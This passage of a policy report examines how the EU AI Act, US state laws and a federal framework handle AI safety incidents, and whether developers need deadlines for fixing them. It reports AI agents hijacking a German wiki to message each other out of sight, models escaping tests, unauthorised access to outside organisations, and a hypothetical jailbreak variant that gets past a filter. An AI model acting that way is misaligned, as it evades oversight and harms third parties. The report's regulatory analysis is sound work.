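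It is less clear when a company has to report misbehaviour that does little visible harm. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported this but would not say when. In May, OpenAI's models also escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software, but OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats this as a breach of the reporting rules, but adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. Early reports would be most useful in these cases, because both incidents came before the attack on Hugging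 Face.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion, well over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

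The Act also lets the Commission request specific safeguards if its evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Either step would be close to an order to fix a known failure, and the Commission could include tests that the repaired model has to pass. The Commission probably doesn't have enough staff to do this often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

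The Commission started by requesting information from AI companies, and by 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 of them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital, in some of these requests the Commission asked about safeguards and also about what developers had done in response to safety recommendations from outside evaluators. The companies' answers could show whether known failures remained unfixed, but the Commission has not published them.

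Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic over a Claude model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during a test. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

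On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the research exemption applies

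The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the German think tank cep, points out that the research model behind the attack was unreleased and that OpenAI was testing it internally. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. On this reading, the Commission would have no authority over OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July, even though that is the kind of failed fix a regulator would most want to examine.

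The exemption may not apply to these incidents. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although neither company intended its test to reach the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, helped with the break-in, so part of the case may depend on whether it was on the market by then.

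Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about what the AI Office can do about a model that a company is still testing. He attributes the difficulty to the Act being designed as a product law, which depends on when a company puts something on the market.

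The exemption is useful because laboratories could hardly study dangerous behaviour if every failed experiment led to an investigation. That is little reason to exempt a test that has broken into someone else's computers. But the text may still protect the companies, and the Commission's first formal decision would probably be challenged in court.

Even if the Commission clearly won, the failure might recur. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company facing market restrictions could say it had shut down the model and was using a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, such as limits on internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem.

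### A voluntary federal framework

The US federal government has no comparable law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework covers testing before launch, so it sets no deadline or penalty for failures discovered later. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because of the export controls on Fable 5. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not release details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests check for failures that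 developers have already promised to fix.

After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) describes the bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow down dangerous models. The government could then stop the harm while a developer works on a repair, but this power would not define what the repair has to achieve.

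### A jailbreak that returns without hurting anyone

Suppose that on 2 March 2027 a researcher reports to a large developer a universal jailbreak that gets its model to give expert help with biological weapons. The developer installs a filter on 6 April and announces that it has fixed the problem. On 9 June the researcher finds that a slightly altered version of the jailbreak works. Nobody has used either version to hurt anyone. The developer sells the model in all three states and in the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice.

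| Date | State laws | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March: report | No incident report; the developer must do whatever its framework promises for such cases | No serious incident report; the developer must reassess the risk if the jailbreak undermines its earlier reasons for accepting it |
| 6 April: filter | The announcement must not be materially misleading | Any updated risk assessment must take account of the filter and how well it works |
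| 9 June: recurrence | No incident report; repeating the April announcement could now be a violation | Stronger grounds for a reassessment; the Commission can ask for test results or evaluate the model itself |

The state reporting duties don't apply because the jailbreak isn't one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. It creates a serious risk, but the first three kinds require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and here a user is tricking the model. In 2027 only California and New York require the developer to follow a framework, since Illinois's requirement starts a year later. If the developer had retrained the model instead of adding a filter, it might also have had to publish a new transparency report, which the states require for a "substantially modified" model.

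The developer has no duty on any of the three dates to tell the researcher whether it has fixed the jailbreak, warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness, or announce that the failure has come back. No rule expressly requires it to test variants before calling the jailbreak fixed. The state transparency reports must give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

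The result changes if someone uses the altered version in June and poisons one person. In the EU, serious harm to that person's health would trigger the 15-day reporting deadline, or the ten-day deadline if they died. It is less certain that the states would require a report. Their laws cover harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true, and lawyers could disagree about whether one victim is enough when such a risk is defined as involving more than 50.

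### The argument over deadlines for fixes

The best reason for a legal deadline is that the developer alone now decides how long people stay exposed. In the invented case, the developer took 35 days to install a filter, and the state reporting rules would have applied in the same way if it had taken six months. Developers can often build a filter within days, so a deadline for some protection would be realistic for many failures. A deadline would also give companies a reason to keep enough staff for the work, and a missed date is easier to prove than an inadequate fix.

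Governments have set deadlines for fixing known flaws in ordinary software. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, normally within two weeks if the flaw was new. Those agencies mostly had to install existing patches, whereas an AI developer has to invent its fix and may not know in advance whether it will work.

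The main objection to a deadline is that it rewards speed over coverage. The April filter would have met a 60-day deadline and still failed in June. In another invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a day with variants of a jailbreak, and all succeed until the developer acts. The developer can release a narrow filter in five days that blocks 30% of the variants, or a broader one in 40 days that blocks 90%.

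| What the developer does | Successful attempts in 180 days |
|---|---|
| Installs the narrow filter and closes the case | 12,750 |
| Waits for the broader filter | 5,400 |
| Installs the narrow filter, then replaces it with the broader one | 4,350 |

A five-day deadline would help if it moved a company from the second row to the third. But if the company closed the case after meeting the deadline, the deadline would more than double the number of successful attacks.

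A deadline for eliminating a failure would also be impossible to meet in some cases, because testers keep finding new jailbreaks in every leading model. Companies would have to withdraw useful products or block far too much, as Anthropic's new classifier did to programmers. If the deadline ran from when a company accepted a report as serious, the company would also have a reason to rate reports as less serious. Running it from when the company has learned the relevant facts, as New York's rule for incidents does, would reduce that problem but not remove it.

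These objections are strong against a deadline for a complete repair, but much weaker against deadlines for steps that a developer controls, such as acknowledging a report, putting some protection in place and publishing the results of a later test on variants. The EU Code already sets this kind of deadline for serious incidents, with updates due every four weeks. Lawmakers could extend these updates to severe jailbreaks that haven't hurt anyone yet, but the AI Office would need more than 36 evaluators to check what companies sent.
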